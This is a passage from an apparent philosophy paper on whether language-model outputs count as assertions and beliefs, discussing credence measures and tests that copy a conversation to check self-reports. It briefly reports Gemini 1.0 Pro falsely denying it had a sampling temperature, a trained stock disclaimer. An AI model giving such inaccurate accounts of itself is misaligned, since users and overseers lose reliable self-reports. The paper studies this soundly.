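*AI assertion* sets a different test for assertion, requiring that a system's outputs have the function of describing things and that those who deal with the system can sanction it. Networks trained only to continue text fail the first requirement. A middle position is that chatbots make proto-assertions, a category suggested by the way the ability to assert develops. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) takes the most sceptical position, arguing that models' outputs have no literal meaning because models lack the intentions that meaning requires.

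If "Canberra is the capital" isn't an assertion when a model outputs it, the absurdity disappears. But then "I have no beliefs" presumably isn't an assertion either, so it doesn't report that the model lacks beliefs. Pair agreement would then measure only how consistent two pieces of text are.

The simplest explanation is that the model produces the disclaimer because training rewarded it, whatever the model's internal states are. Comșa and Shanahan found a similar stock disclaimer that was false. When they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its sampling temperature, it replied, "As a large language model, I do not have a specific sampling temperature." It did have one, and it gave an estimate once the prompt stated this. DeTure's figures also fit this explanation. Some models usually denied having experiences but rarely denied having preferences, as one would expect if developers had trained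 them on particular topics.

Hofweber and colleagues' way of measuring credence suits this explanation. They add up the probabilities of all the replies that affirm p, do the same for the replies that deny it, and ignore everything else:

credence in p = P(affirm) / (P(affirm) + P(deny)).

Under one proposal, if a model affirms p with probability 0.60, denies it with probability 0.05 and otherwise recites a disclaimer, its credence in p is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 0.92. The proposal also splits "I am quite sure that p" into an affirmation of p and a comment on the speaker's own state. By the same method, "Canberra is the capital, but I have no beliefs" contains an affirmation that Canberra is the capital, which counts in full.

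A tester can check whether a model's denial that it has beliefs is only a stock phrase by looking at what else the model says about itself. A model with a considered view that it has no beliefs should also avoid saying that it was mistaken, changed its mind or was surprised. If it corrects an error with "I was wrong to think that Sydney was the capital" and then denies ever having had a belief, it probably isn't applying a view about its own mind. For now, the best-supported explanation is that such denials are stock phrases, though the evidence comes from questions about temperature, preferences and experiences rather than beliefs about ordinary facts.

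### A belief that lasts as long as the question

A defender of Shoemaker can reply that human beliefs waver too. Someone may think on Monday that a bridge is safe and on Tuesday that it isn't. If a friend asked one of the paired questions on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the answers would conflict, but the person would have known what they believed both times. A juror may give up a firm opinion after two days of argument, and nobody concludes that the juror never had one. The principle requires only that the agent has the belief while answering both questions.

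This reply deals with much of the evidence about stability. A model that stops agreeing that the Earth is round on the eighth turn of a conversation may still have believed it on the first, and the principle can apply at both points. The reply doesn't help with the guessing game, where the model may have had no pick until someone asked for one, in which case its answer created the state it seemed to report.

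A single reply that answers both the first-order question and the question about belief might take only a few dozen tokens. Everyone can accept that the principle applies over such a short stretch, except those who think only a single forward pass could be a believer. Within one reply, though, the model can match its second answer to its first just by reading what it has already written. Asking the questions in separate conversations prevents this, but on some views each conversation has a different believer.

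Copying a conversation avoids most of both problems. The tester has the model reason about p without stating a conclusion, copies the conversation, and asks the first-order question in one copy and the belief question in the other. Luo and colleagues and Smolin and Wilder made similar copies for other purposes. Both copies start from the same text and almost the same internal states, and neither contains the other's answer. The tester also asks the same question in both copies of some pairs to measure how often answers differ by chance. Suppose answers to the same question conflict in 4% of pairs, while answers to the two different questions conflict in 30%. An unstable belief can't explain the difference, because both copies started with whatever the model believed when the tester made them.
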